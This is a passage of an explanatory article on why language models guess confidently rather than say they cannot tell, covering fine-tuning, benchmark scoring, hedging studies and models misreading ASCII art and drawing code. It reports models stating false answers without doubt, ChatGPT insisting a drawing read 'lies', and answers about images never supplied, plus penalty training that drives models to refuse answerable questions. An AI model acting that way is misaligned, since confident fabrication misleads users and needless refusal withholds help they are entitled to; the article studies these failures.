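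The 163-million-parameter models still favored frequently mentioned countries after learning the correct method. Late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was the country with more mentions.

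## Why models name an answer instead of saying they cannot tell

A model that cannot read a drawing could reply "I can't make this out", since it assigns that reply a probability just as it does the name of an object. The prior explains why the model answers "mountain" more often than "house" or "tent", but not why it names an object instead of saying that it can't read the drawing. That depends largely on what developers reward after pretraining, the long first round of training on general text.

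### What fine-tuning teaches about unfamiliar questions

In fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further, often on example questions with good answers. Some of those answers contain facts the model never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that these examples teach the model how to respond whenever it lacks the relevant knowledge. ("Hallucinating" here means producing plausible falsehoods.)

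During fine-tuning, a model can lower its loss on a familiar example by linking the question to an answer it has already learned. It has little to link when the example is unfamiliar, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions generally look like. Kang and colleagues call the best prediction it can make this way a "blind guess". This resembles the constant prediction that other networks revert to, but it reflects only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

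The experiments used Llama 2 7B (7 billion parameters) and two question sets, the multiple-choice MMLU and the short-answer TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a TriviaQA question was, the researchers sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones.

Researchers fine-tuned two models on different sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to unfamiliar questions were only B or C, in equal numbers. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

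The researchers fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions. It still answered most familiar questions correctly, but increasingly said "I don't know" as questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity. It said "I don't know" about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions, which shows that the second model's behavior depended on which questions carried the label rather than how many did.

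Training a model to name the object in drawings it cannot read may teach it to guess whenever it can't tell what a drawing shows. If most of those drawings show mountains, it would learn to guess "mountain". Labeling them "I can't make this out" should make that the default answer instead. Similar training can teach vision-language models to decline to answer when they receive no image.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding or penalizing its outputs, the model's default response also depended on the training signal. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options then earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3, or −1.75 points on average. Guessing was therefore better than abstaining when abstaining also lost 3 points, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when there was no penalty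 for doing so.

A reward model, a separate network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, can train a language model to make up facts. If the reward model learned from high-scoring answers whose facts it could not check, it tends to give high scores to other claims it cannot check. Kang and colleagues built a reward model that gave such claims low scores instead. With it, 80% of the facts in summaries of film and book plots were true, compared with 54% with an ordinary reward model and 45% without reinforcement learning.

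### Later tests of the idea

Relabeling a whole answer works for trivia, but a model may recall only half the facts in a biography. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore edited training answers claim by claim. For each factual claim, GPT-5-mini wrote five questions, and the model to be fine-tuned answered each question twice. If the model could not recall the claim consistently, the researchers removed the claim from the answer. If too little of the answer was left, they replaced it with a refusal.

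They then asked a fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, it declined 4 requests, and evidence supported 36% of the claims it made. After the claim-by-claim treatment, it declined 252, and evidence supported 56% of its claims, but the total number of supported claims fell by about half. On a test of real and invented concepts, the treated model declined 66% of questions about invented concepts, up from 44%, but also about 27% of answerable questions, up from 12%.

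More refusals in the training data could explain part of this, so Becker and colleagues kept the number fixed at 302 of 2,079 examples and varied how many of the factual claims in the other answers the model already knew. When the model knew all of them, it later declined to write 214 of 500 biographies. When it knew half, it declined 13, and when it knew none, it declined 4. Training on unknown claims therefore almost cancelled the effect of the refusals, as the blind-guess account predicts, though the researchers did not control for answer length, which also differed somewhat. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a related method that weights training examples by how well the model knows them. This improved "I don't know" answers while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

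Fine-tuning can also cause wrong answers without teaching a model to guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model thousands of new facts, and its accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly fell by about 15 percentage points. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. A million facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while facts about places named by random codes cut it by at most 4. If the model had only picked up a habit of answering regardless of what it knew, both kinds of facts should have done similar damage.

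This result is compatible with the blind-guess account because it concerns questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, while that account concerns questions it could never answer. A confident wrong answer may be a guess the model learned to make or an error caused by fine-tuning damaging its recall of a fact.

Later training can make refusals more or less common. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and that adding unanswerable math problems to the training data reduced this effect. By contrast, Becker and colleagues found that in the published versions of OLMo 3 7B, refusals on the 500 biographies rose from 9 after fine-tuning to 200 after training on preferred answers, and to 229 after reinforcement learning.

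### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers could train models to abstain more often, so the fact that models still guess needs further explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points to the tests that developers use to compare models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that pretraining leads to some false statements even when the training text has no errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could replace many of these errors with "I don't know", but most tests would then give the model a lower score.

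Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, and the best guess is the most probable answer. For an unreadable drawing, that is the answer with the highest prior.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

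*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The table compares the 20% guess with the 72% "mountain" from the invented example of the slashes.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if more confident than | Expected score, 20% guess | Expected score, 72% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.20 | −0.12 |
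| 9 | 90% | −7.00 | −1.80 |

With a penalty of 1, a model should name the mountain but withhold the 20% guess, and with a penalty of 3 it should abstain on both. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust to it. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

The journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

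| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

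They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores. Stating the rule did not fully stop the guessing, though. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

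### Objections to the scoring argument

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument that accuracy scoring encourages guessing is stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open questions. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right. Asked for a stranger's birthday, it would be right about once in 365 tries. When a question has millions of possible answers, random guessing gains almost nothing. But a model that guesses from its prior favors common answers. If 57% of simple drawings show mountains, answering "mountain" scores well even when the model receives no picture. Scoring by accuracy therefore encourages guessing most strongly where a few answers are very common.

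A second difficulty is that benchmark scores do not directly train models. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence which data, methods and models developers choose. This is plausible, but their experiments show what accuracy scoring favors, not how much of today's guessing it caused. The reinforcement-learning results are more direct evidence because the score is the training signal in those experiments.

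However, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with error penalties can lead a model to refuse everything. If answering every question loses points on average, training makes all answers less likely, including answers to questions the model could get right. Once the model rarely answers, it gets little feedback to teach it to start again. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but that pull fades at the same rate as the feedback. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, so the training appears to be working.

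In their tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. The Llama model that Kang and colleagues trained with penalties kept answering familiar questions, so this collapse is not inevitable. The mathematical proof also relies on a simplified model of the decision to answer, which does not cover ordinary language models. Che and colleagues suggest training the model to answer every time and report its confidence, with a score that rewards accurate confidence reports. The software running the model can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence level.

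Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out some ambiguous questions. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nothing in the question shows that this answer is wrong. Scoring answers as correct, wrong or abstained also gives no separate credit for asking "which kind of phone?", even though that would often be the most useful reply.

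### How often models ask or hedge

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models ask such questions. It used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which human annotators had marked the ambiguous questions. The sample included 575 ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. The study tested six OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.5 models and two Qwen2.5 models. In one test, each model answered the questions, and in another it judged whether they were ambiguous.

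Most models labeled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. But when they just had to answer, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases, and most asked less often. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

The gap is real, but the first result may not show that the models know a question is ambiguous. Many of them also labeled clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would get all the ambiguous ones right. GPT-4 tended to label questions clear instead, and recognized only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. All ten models were at least a year old when the study appeared, so its 5% figure may not hold for newer ones.

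In a second study, *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models with publicly available weights: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They took 142 factual questions from existing test sets and asked each in two versions, one complete and one without the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters judged whether each answer was correct and whether its wording expressed doubt.

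The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, and the rate was similar for all five. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The models stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%).

The clarification rate is far higher than the one Su and Cardie found, but the two tests differ in their questions as well as the age of their models. "This chief" clearly refers to someone the question never names, while "Who played Annie?" looks complete to anyone who knows only one of the films. The 33.7% figure also includes refusals. The results suggest that models sometimes ask when information is obviously missing, but neither study shows that they do so reliably.

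Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The raters counted plain statements and answers containing words such as "likely" as unhedged, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely". The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference small enough to be chance.

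The study has some weaknesses. Its instructions to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caveats, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. The researchers also had to correct 247 labels after finding that the raters had often counted requests for clarification as wrong answers.

### What a confident tone reveals

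In tests by Sadi and colleagues, about 44% of all attempted answers were wrong. Answers without a hedge were only slightly more reliable, with 40% wrong. Hedges were more informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but most errors came without one. The researchers summarize this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. The result was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 that would mean wording doesn't help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

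These figures measure whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it. The model may say "This is a mountain" in the same words whether it read the drawing or gave its default answer. Fine-tuning on examples that all name an object also teaches the model to name one in a plain statement, whether or not it could read the picture.

A model's "I can't tell" should also be interpreted with caution. When only the instructions changed, GPT-5-mini went from leaving 63% of questions unanswered to leaving almost none. Whether it answered depended on both what it knew and how sure it had to be before answering.

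A stated assumption is more useful than a general hedge such as "It might be a mountain," which gives the user nothing to check. With "If this is a landscape, it shows a mountain," the user can see what the answer depends on and correct it if they drew a tent.

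## Pictures written as text: ASCII art, drawing code and number grids

A language model can fail to recognize a picture even when its input contains every line of the drawing. This often happens in image-as-text tasks, where the picture is given as typed characters, drawing code or a grid of numbers. Most people recognize such a picture at a glance once a screen displays it properly, but a model has to work out the layout from a sequence of tokens. If it can't, it has to guess mostly from its prior.

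### From rows and columns to a sequence

Here is a small tent with a door flap:

```
    /\
   /  \
  / /\ \
```

On the screen, the flap is directly below the peak. A computer stores the same drawing as a single string of 23 characters. With dots for spaces and arrows for line breaks, the string looks like this:

```
····/\↵···/··\↵··/·/\·\
```

The left slash of the peak is the 5th character and the left slash of the flap is the 20th. Both are in column 5, but the string doesn't mark them as aligned. To work this out, a reader has to notice that the third line begins after character 15 and subtract 15 from 20.

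Tokenization makes this harder. A tokenizer merges characters that often occur together, so the model receives groups of characters of varying length. The table shows one possible grouping (real tokenizers differ):

| Line | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `····` `/\` `↵` | 3 |
| 2 | `···` `/` `··` `\` `↵` | 5 |
| 3 | `··/` `·/` `\` `·\` | 4 |

The peak is now one token, while the flap, made of the same two characters, is split between two. The lines also differ in their number of tokens, so moving straight down one row doesn't correspond to any fixed step in the sequence. Image encoders avoid this problem by cutting a picture into patches and giving the model each patch's horizontal and vertical position (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025, *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*).

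Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, show an ASCII drawing of a dog that becomes 13 tokens, and they suspect that tokenization is the main obstacle to reading such drawings. The spaces and line breaks are still in the sequence, so a model could in principle reconstruct every column. Models do retain some information about line length. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, found that a model's internal response to the eyes in an ASCII face depended partly on how many characters each line contained.

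The layout is lost when software deletes line breaks and repeated spaces. The tent becomes `/\ / \ / /\ \`, which is ambiguous to every reader because nobody can tell where the flap was. The intact drawing still has its layout, but it is unreadable to a model that cannot reconstruct the columns.

### What each format preserves

ASCII art is one of several ways to write a picture as text. Each format makes some relations explicit and leaves the model to infer others.

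| Format | Stated directly | Left to work out |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII art | which characters are next to each other in a line | which characters line up vertically, and what outline they form |
| Drawing code | types of shapes, coordinates, sizes and often colors | how the shapes overlap, and what they depict together |
| Number grid | the value of every cell, in order | column positions, and which cells form a shape |

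The most common drawing code is SVG, short for Scalable Vector Graphics. In SVG, the tent could look like this:

```
<polygon points="0,100 50,0 100,100" fill="orange"/>
<polygon points="40,100 50,60 60,100" fill="black"/>
```

The first line draws an orange triangle and the second draws a small black one inside it. Both triangles peak at a horizontal position of 50, so their alignment is explicit in the code, whereas a reader of ASCII art has to calculate it. Nothing in the code identifies the triangles as a tent. Deleting the second line and changing "orange" to "brown" would leave code that could equally represent a tent or a mountain.

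A number grid gives one value per cell, usually a color. Wen and colleagues tested several ways of writing such grids, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google. They asked the model to describe what five grids from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about small colored grids, each contained and where. Each description started with 100 points and lost points for every missing, misplaced or invented feature, so a very poor one could score below zero.

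| Text format | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nested lists | `[[1,0,0,4],[1,8,9,4]]` | 86.0 |
| Labeled columns without separators | `B: 208` | 78.3 |
| Rows with spaces | `1 0 0 4` | 73.5 |
| Labeled rows without separators | `R2: 1004` | 70.6 |

This ranking is shaky because it depends on only three of the grids. All four formats scored 100 on the other two. Results also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the test with one of their image formats, its score on one grid fell from 90 to 50.

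The individual errors were near misses, with no sign of a default answer. The model put a green cell in column Q instead of column P when the rows were labeled, and two cells in row 1 instead of row 2 when the columns were labeled. The labels identified each line, but the model still had to count along it and was off by one. Models came closer to a default answer on a grid with a winding divider, where they often described the irregular areas as plain rectangles.

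### Default answers to typed words

Large letters typed as ASCII art make default answers easier to spot, because a word is either right or wrong. In 2023, Janelle Shane tested several chatbots for her blog AI Weirdness. She asked ChatGPT to draw the word "lies", and it produced letters that clearly read "SIP" but maintained that they read "lies". When Shane pasted the drawing into a new conversation and asked what it said, ChatGPT answered "HELLO".

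Google's Bard, given the same drawing, answered "Google" and explained how the letters were formed, including an L made of two lines. Microsoft's Bing was given a different drawing and answered "BING". The chat window had stripped the formatting from that drawing.

"HELLO" and "Google" share no letters with "SIP", and both have more letters than the drawing. Shane argues that ChatGPT gave a common answer once it had no earlier conversation to follow. This is plausible, since "hello" is often used in demonstrations. "Google" and "BING" may instead come from hidden instructions, which chatbots often receive and which contain the product's name. A word that has just appeared in the input can become more probable even if it wasn't especially common in training.

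Bard's explanation of the letters shows that a model can describe a drawing in detail and still misread it completely. Bing's case differs from the other two because nobody could have read its input.

A default can also determine what a model draws. When Shane asked Bard for ASCII art of the word "accuracy" and then of a whole sentence, it drew cows both times. She suspects that the training data contained many drawings from Cowsay, a Linux program that prints cows made of text characters.

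An informal test suggests that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, doesn't always guess common words. The test showed it the word "PREFAB" in large typed letters. A typed E and F can look alike except for the bottom stroke, and F is more likely than E after "PRE" in English. A model that filled in unreadable letters with common words should therefore have chosen F, but GPT-4o produced "PREE". Letter frequency could still explain the error, because E is the most common letter in English and a model that handles letters one at a time might default to it. GPT-4o may also have misread the stroke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, passed two out of two similar checks.

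The same tester at first thought GPT-4o was unlikely to have memorized a drawing of the word "BREAKFAST", but then found a very similar one online. A right answer can therefore come from memory of a particular drawing, as well as from reading the one in the prompt or from a default guess that happens to be correct.

These are anecdotes about old models, with one or two answers each. Neither they nor the benchmark results below involve "mountain", so it remains an invented example of a default answer to an unreadable drawing.

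*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, April 2026) reports a larger test that used random strings, so models could not rely on common words to guess the answer. It had 500 strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits, drawn in more than 50 styles of ASCII lettering. None of the models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got a single string entirely right, whether they received it as text or as an image.

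A model can score zero and still read some characters correctly, because one wrong character makes the whole string count as wrong. Even a model that read each character correctly 40% of the time would probably get none of the 500 strings right. Chong therefore also measured how similar the answers were to the correct strings. Gemini 3 Flash reached 39% from text and 55% from images, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19% from text. Unrelated strings also share some characters by chance, so the 19% may reflect very little reading.

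Chong told the models to make their best guess and not to mention uncertainty. The results therefore show how poorly these models read the letters, but not whether they would otherwise have expressed uncertainty.

### Recognizing typed drawings

ASCIIEval is the most thorough test using drawings of objects. Jia and colleagues collected 3,526 drawings by human artists and removed words from them, because a caption would give the answer away. The drawings cover 359 concepts, such as particular animals, vehicles and foods, sorted into 23 groups. For each drawing, a model had to choose among four concepts, so blind guessing would be right 25% of the time. Three people each answered 100 questions and averaged 98.33% correct.

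The benchmark first appeared in 2024, and Jia and colleagues later extended it to models from 2025. The table gives selected models' scores for drawings supplied as text and for the same drawings supplied as images. The last column roughly estimates the share of drawings each model recognized from text, assuming it picked at random among the four options for the rest. A model that recognized a share *k* would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* is the percentage score minus 25, divided by 75.

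| Model | Score from text | Score from image | Estimated share recognized from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9% | – | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.7% | – | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 60.7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3% | – | 4% |

GPT-5 scored 32 points lower when it received the drawings as text instead of images. The drawings and answer options were the same, so lack of knowledge about the objects cannot explain the difference. GPT-5 could not read the text form of many drawings that it could name from an image.

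Giving models both the text and the image didn't help. GPT-5 scored 86.4% with both, slightly less than with the image alone, and some models' scores fell much more. But Wen and colleagues found that adding an image to the text improved Gemini's solutions to one ARC-AGI puzzle. The results probably differ because a number grid contains exact positions that are hard to read from an image, whereas the typed characters of a drawing add little to a clear picture of it.

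Models reading text did best on short drawings, in which revealing characters such as a dog's eyes and nose are close together in one line. They did worse on larger drawings, where the shape depends on the arrangement of many lines. This fits the idea that models can use neighboring characters but have trouble with columns.

Jia and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to read the drawings. It usually scored 28.28%. It scored 27.21% when allowed to reason before answering, and 26.23% after fine-tuning on drawings with correct answers. They then gave GPT-5 each training drawing as both text and image, and GPT-5 described the drawing's parts before naming the object. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 6,309 of these explanations raised its score to 35.66%.

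By the rough estimate above, the share of drawings the model recognized grew from about 4% to 14%. Jia and colleagues think it learned to recognize memorized fragments and combine them into an answer, and they doubt that it learned to see whole drawings. Its answers would still depend more on the drawing than before, even if it understood the layout no better.

### What the four options control for

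A model could score well on a badly designed test by favoring common answers. ASCIIEval limits this by choosing the three wrong options for each drawing at random from the same group as the right one, so a general preference for animals doesn't help when all four options are animals. It also averages the overall score over concepts, so a concept with 170 drawings counts no more than a concept with one.

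A hypothetical test with ten animals shows why the averaging matters. Suppose 91 of 100 drawings show cats, and each of the other nine animals appears once. A model ignores the drawings, answers "cat" whenever that is one of the four options, and otherwise picks at random. It gets all 91 cats right. For the other nine drawings, "cat" is an option a third of the time, and the model then answers wrongly. The rest of the time it has a one in four chance of being right, so its expected accuracy across the nine drawings is one in six.

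The model scores 92.5% when accuracy is averaged over drawings, but only 25%, the same as blind guessing, when it is averaged over concepts. Any fixed order of preference that ignores the drawing would also score 25% on average if all concepts in a group count equally and the wrong options are random, because each of the four options is then equally likely to be right.

A score well above 25% is therefore good evidence that the drawings influenced the answers, but it doesn't show how. A model might recognize an outline, remember a drawing from an online gallery, or associate certain characters with fish. The score also doesn't show which wrong answers the model gave. If it chose "cat" in most of its errors, that would suggest a default, but checking this requires a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gave each answer for each kind of drawing.

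One of the benchmark's side experiments is easy to misread for this reason. Jia and colleagues picked 100 drawings that the model Llava-v1.6-34B had named correctly from text, from an image and from both together. When they replaced 20% of the characters with spaces, the model still named 84% of the drawings correctly from text, compared with 94% for people.

Most of Llava's correct text answers were probably lucky guesses rather than robust reading, because its overall score from text was only 28.6%. A guess that comes from a fixed preference for one option doesn't depend on the characters, so it stays the same when they disappear. Stable answers are evidence of reading only if the model can also tell one drawing from another.

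### Two further benchmarks

*ASCIIBench* (2025), by Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ASCIIBench*, gave much higher scores for some of the same kind of work.

This benchmark contains 5,135 drawings in 752 classes and also offers four options per drawing. When given the drawings as text, GPT-4o scored 80%, compared with 43% on ASCIIEval. When given them as images, it scored about 82% on both benchmarks.

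Several differences could explain the gap. Luo and colleagues discarded complex drawings and ambiguous classes, which made the task easier. They removed artists' signatures, but their list of cleaning steps does not mention words inside the drawings, which a model can read directly. The choice of wrong options may also matter, since a bird is easier to tell from a truck than from another bird. A score for "recognizing ASCII art" is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

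Luo and colleagues also displayed the drawings in a font with characters of different widths, so that the columns no longer lined up. GPT-5 still got 71% right from these images. They conclude that the model relies more on the characters than on their positions. But they give no score for GPT-5 with the normal font, so it is unclear how much the distortion lowered its accuracy.

Multiple-choice tests hide default answers because the model must choose from the listed options. *Unlocking the Latent Canvas* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, March 2026) includes a test that asks models to name 200 typed drawings in their own words. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each answer matched the correct label.

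| Model | Correct in its own words | Correct from a list of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0% | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Giving the models a list of categories helped only a little, which suggests that they could not read most of the drawings. The list should have helped much more if they had recognized the drawings and only lacked the right word. There is no human score for comparison, so some of the drawings may be hard for anyone. The judge also belongs to the same family as the best-scoring model.

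Answers like "mountain" could appear in this kind of test. GPT-5.2 was wrong about 86% of the drawings, and a list of its wrong answers would show whether it often guessed the same few common objects, but Zheng and colleagues report only accuracy. All of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, so their scores do not show how well later models read typed drawings.

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 7,000 typed drawings. It scored 14% on the naming test when trained only to name the drawings, and 20% when trained to produce them as well. The second version got 29% right in categories it had trained on, but only 11% in new ones. It had learned something about particular kinds of drawings, and perhaps which labels to expect, but much less about reading drawings in general.

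### Reading drawing code

*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found little sign that models read drawing code more easily, even though such code states positions and shapes exactly. The researchers asked people to draw objects and scenes with simple colored shapes, and recorded each drawing as code in the programming language Processing. They collected new drawings because code from the internet often contains comments and names that reveal what it depicts. The models then chose the right description from five, so blind guessing would be right 20% of the time.

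| Model | Objects (162 drawings) | Scenes (113 drawings) |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci (GPT-3.5 family) | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 21.2% |

With so few drawings, blind guessing would often produce scores three or four points away from 20%. Only GPT-3.5's result for scenes is clearly better than chance, and oddly, the stronger GPT-4 did not match it. These models are also long out of date.

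The more lasting finding is that the models could often draw things they failed to recognize. A model asked to draw a frog already has the concept and can draw a typical one. To recognize a frog, it has to infer the concept from shapes someone else drew. Sharma and colleagues note that the failures tended to involve unusual depictions, where knowing the typical version helps least.

Reading drawing code and reading ASCII art seem to be related skills. Jia and colleagues compared models' scores on ASCII art given as text with their scores on SGP-Bench, a benchmark of questions about pictures written as code, and found a correlation of 0.85. This doesn't prove that the two tasks rely on the same mechanism, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

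Tarng and colleagues found more direct evidence in Anthropic's Claude models, in work they describe as preliminary. They looked at features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. One feature responded to the eyes in a typed face, the circles that served as eyes in an SVG face, and written descriptions of eyes in several languages. The models therefore connected some drawings with the same concepts as words.

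The feature responded only when the context suggested a face. It did not respond to an @ sign alone, but it did after earlier lines had shown the top of a head. In SVG code, it responded to the circles for the eyes only if they came after the circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the start of the code, the response disappeared.

Order also mattered in a drawing of a dog. A person had drawn the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature activated. When the researchers moved the nose's code below the code for the eyes, one did. A language model reads from beginning to end, so it processes an early shape without information about the later ones.

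Once the context suggested an animal, the models' features for facial parts also responded to the wrong shapes. The eye feature responded somewhat to a dog's ears and nose, and after the researchers rearranged the code, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. Tarng and colleagues compare this to people seeing faces in clouds. The expectation here comes from the earlier part of the drawing rather than from overall frequency. The study measured internal activity, so it doesn't show how often such misreadings lead to wrong answers.

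### When the drawing really shows a mountain

In *Can ChatGPT “see”?*, Mayall (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could understand a picture from its code. In April 2023, he asked it for an SVG landscape with a snowy mountain, foothills, clouds, a meadow and a road. He then removed the comments that named these things, pasted the code into a new conversation and asked for labels. GPT-4 labeled the large brown triangle "Mountain 1", the white triangle at its top "Snowcap" and the foothills "Mountain 2".

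The answer "mountain" was right, but it would also have been a good guess. The more often a model that could not read the code would give the same answer, the weaker the evidence that this model read it. Suppose a guessing model follows the invented prior from earlier (57% mountain, 38% house and 5% tent), a model that reads the drawing names it correctly 95% of the time, and reading and guessing seem equally likely before the test.

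| What the drawing shows | Right answer if reading | Right answer if guessing | Chance of reading after a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain | 95% | 57% | 63% |
| tent | 95% | 5% | 95% |

A correct "tent" is strong evidence that the model read the picture, but a correct "mountain" barely changes the odds. With greedy decoding, a model that was only guessing would answer "mountain" every time, so a correct "mountain" would not be evidence of reading.

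Choosing among several attempts weakens the evidence further. Mayall made one to three requests at each step and kept the best result, though he reports that every attempt was decent. With three attempts, the guessing model would say "mountain" at least once 92% of the time. The chance that the model was reading would then rise only from 50% to 52%.

However, GPT-4 gave nine labels, not just "mountain", and matched them to suitable shapes: "Cloud" to the three white circles, "Grass" to the green strip and "Snowcap" to the small white triangle at the peak. A general expectation of landscapes would explain the words but not their placement, so the labels are good evidence that GPT-4 used information in the code.

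Much of that information may have been color. Mayall believed he had removed all the hints, but the code still described a blue and orange background, white circles, brown triangles and a green area. These colors, listed roughly from sky to ground, suggest a landscape even without the triangles' positions. GPT-4 had also drawn the picture, so the drawing followed the same conventions GPT-4 would use to interpret it.

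Two labels differed from the original request. The foothills became a second mountain, and the road became "Ground", although GPT-4 mentioned a possible road when Mayall asked for a description in another conversation. Both labels were broader or more common terms than the originals. A prior could have influenced them, but a low brown triangle may just look like a mountain, and two labels are too few to tell.

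A more demanding test would use the same brown and white triangles to draw something less expected, such as a row of tents with white tops. If GPT-4 still answered "mountain", that would suggest it was guessing from its expectations, whereas "tents" would be hard to explain as a default guess.

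## Answers about images that were never supplied

When a model misidentifies what a picture shows, it is often unclear how much of the picture it processed. But if someone asks "what kind of bird is this?" and the photograph fails to upload, any bird the model names comes from the prompt and what the model learned in training.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer a mirage if it describes a nonexistent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that no image arrived. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model is given a real input but adds false details, such as an invented citation in an essay.

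### Descriptions of nothing

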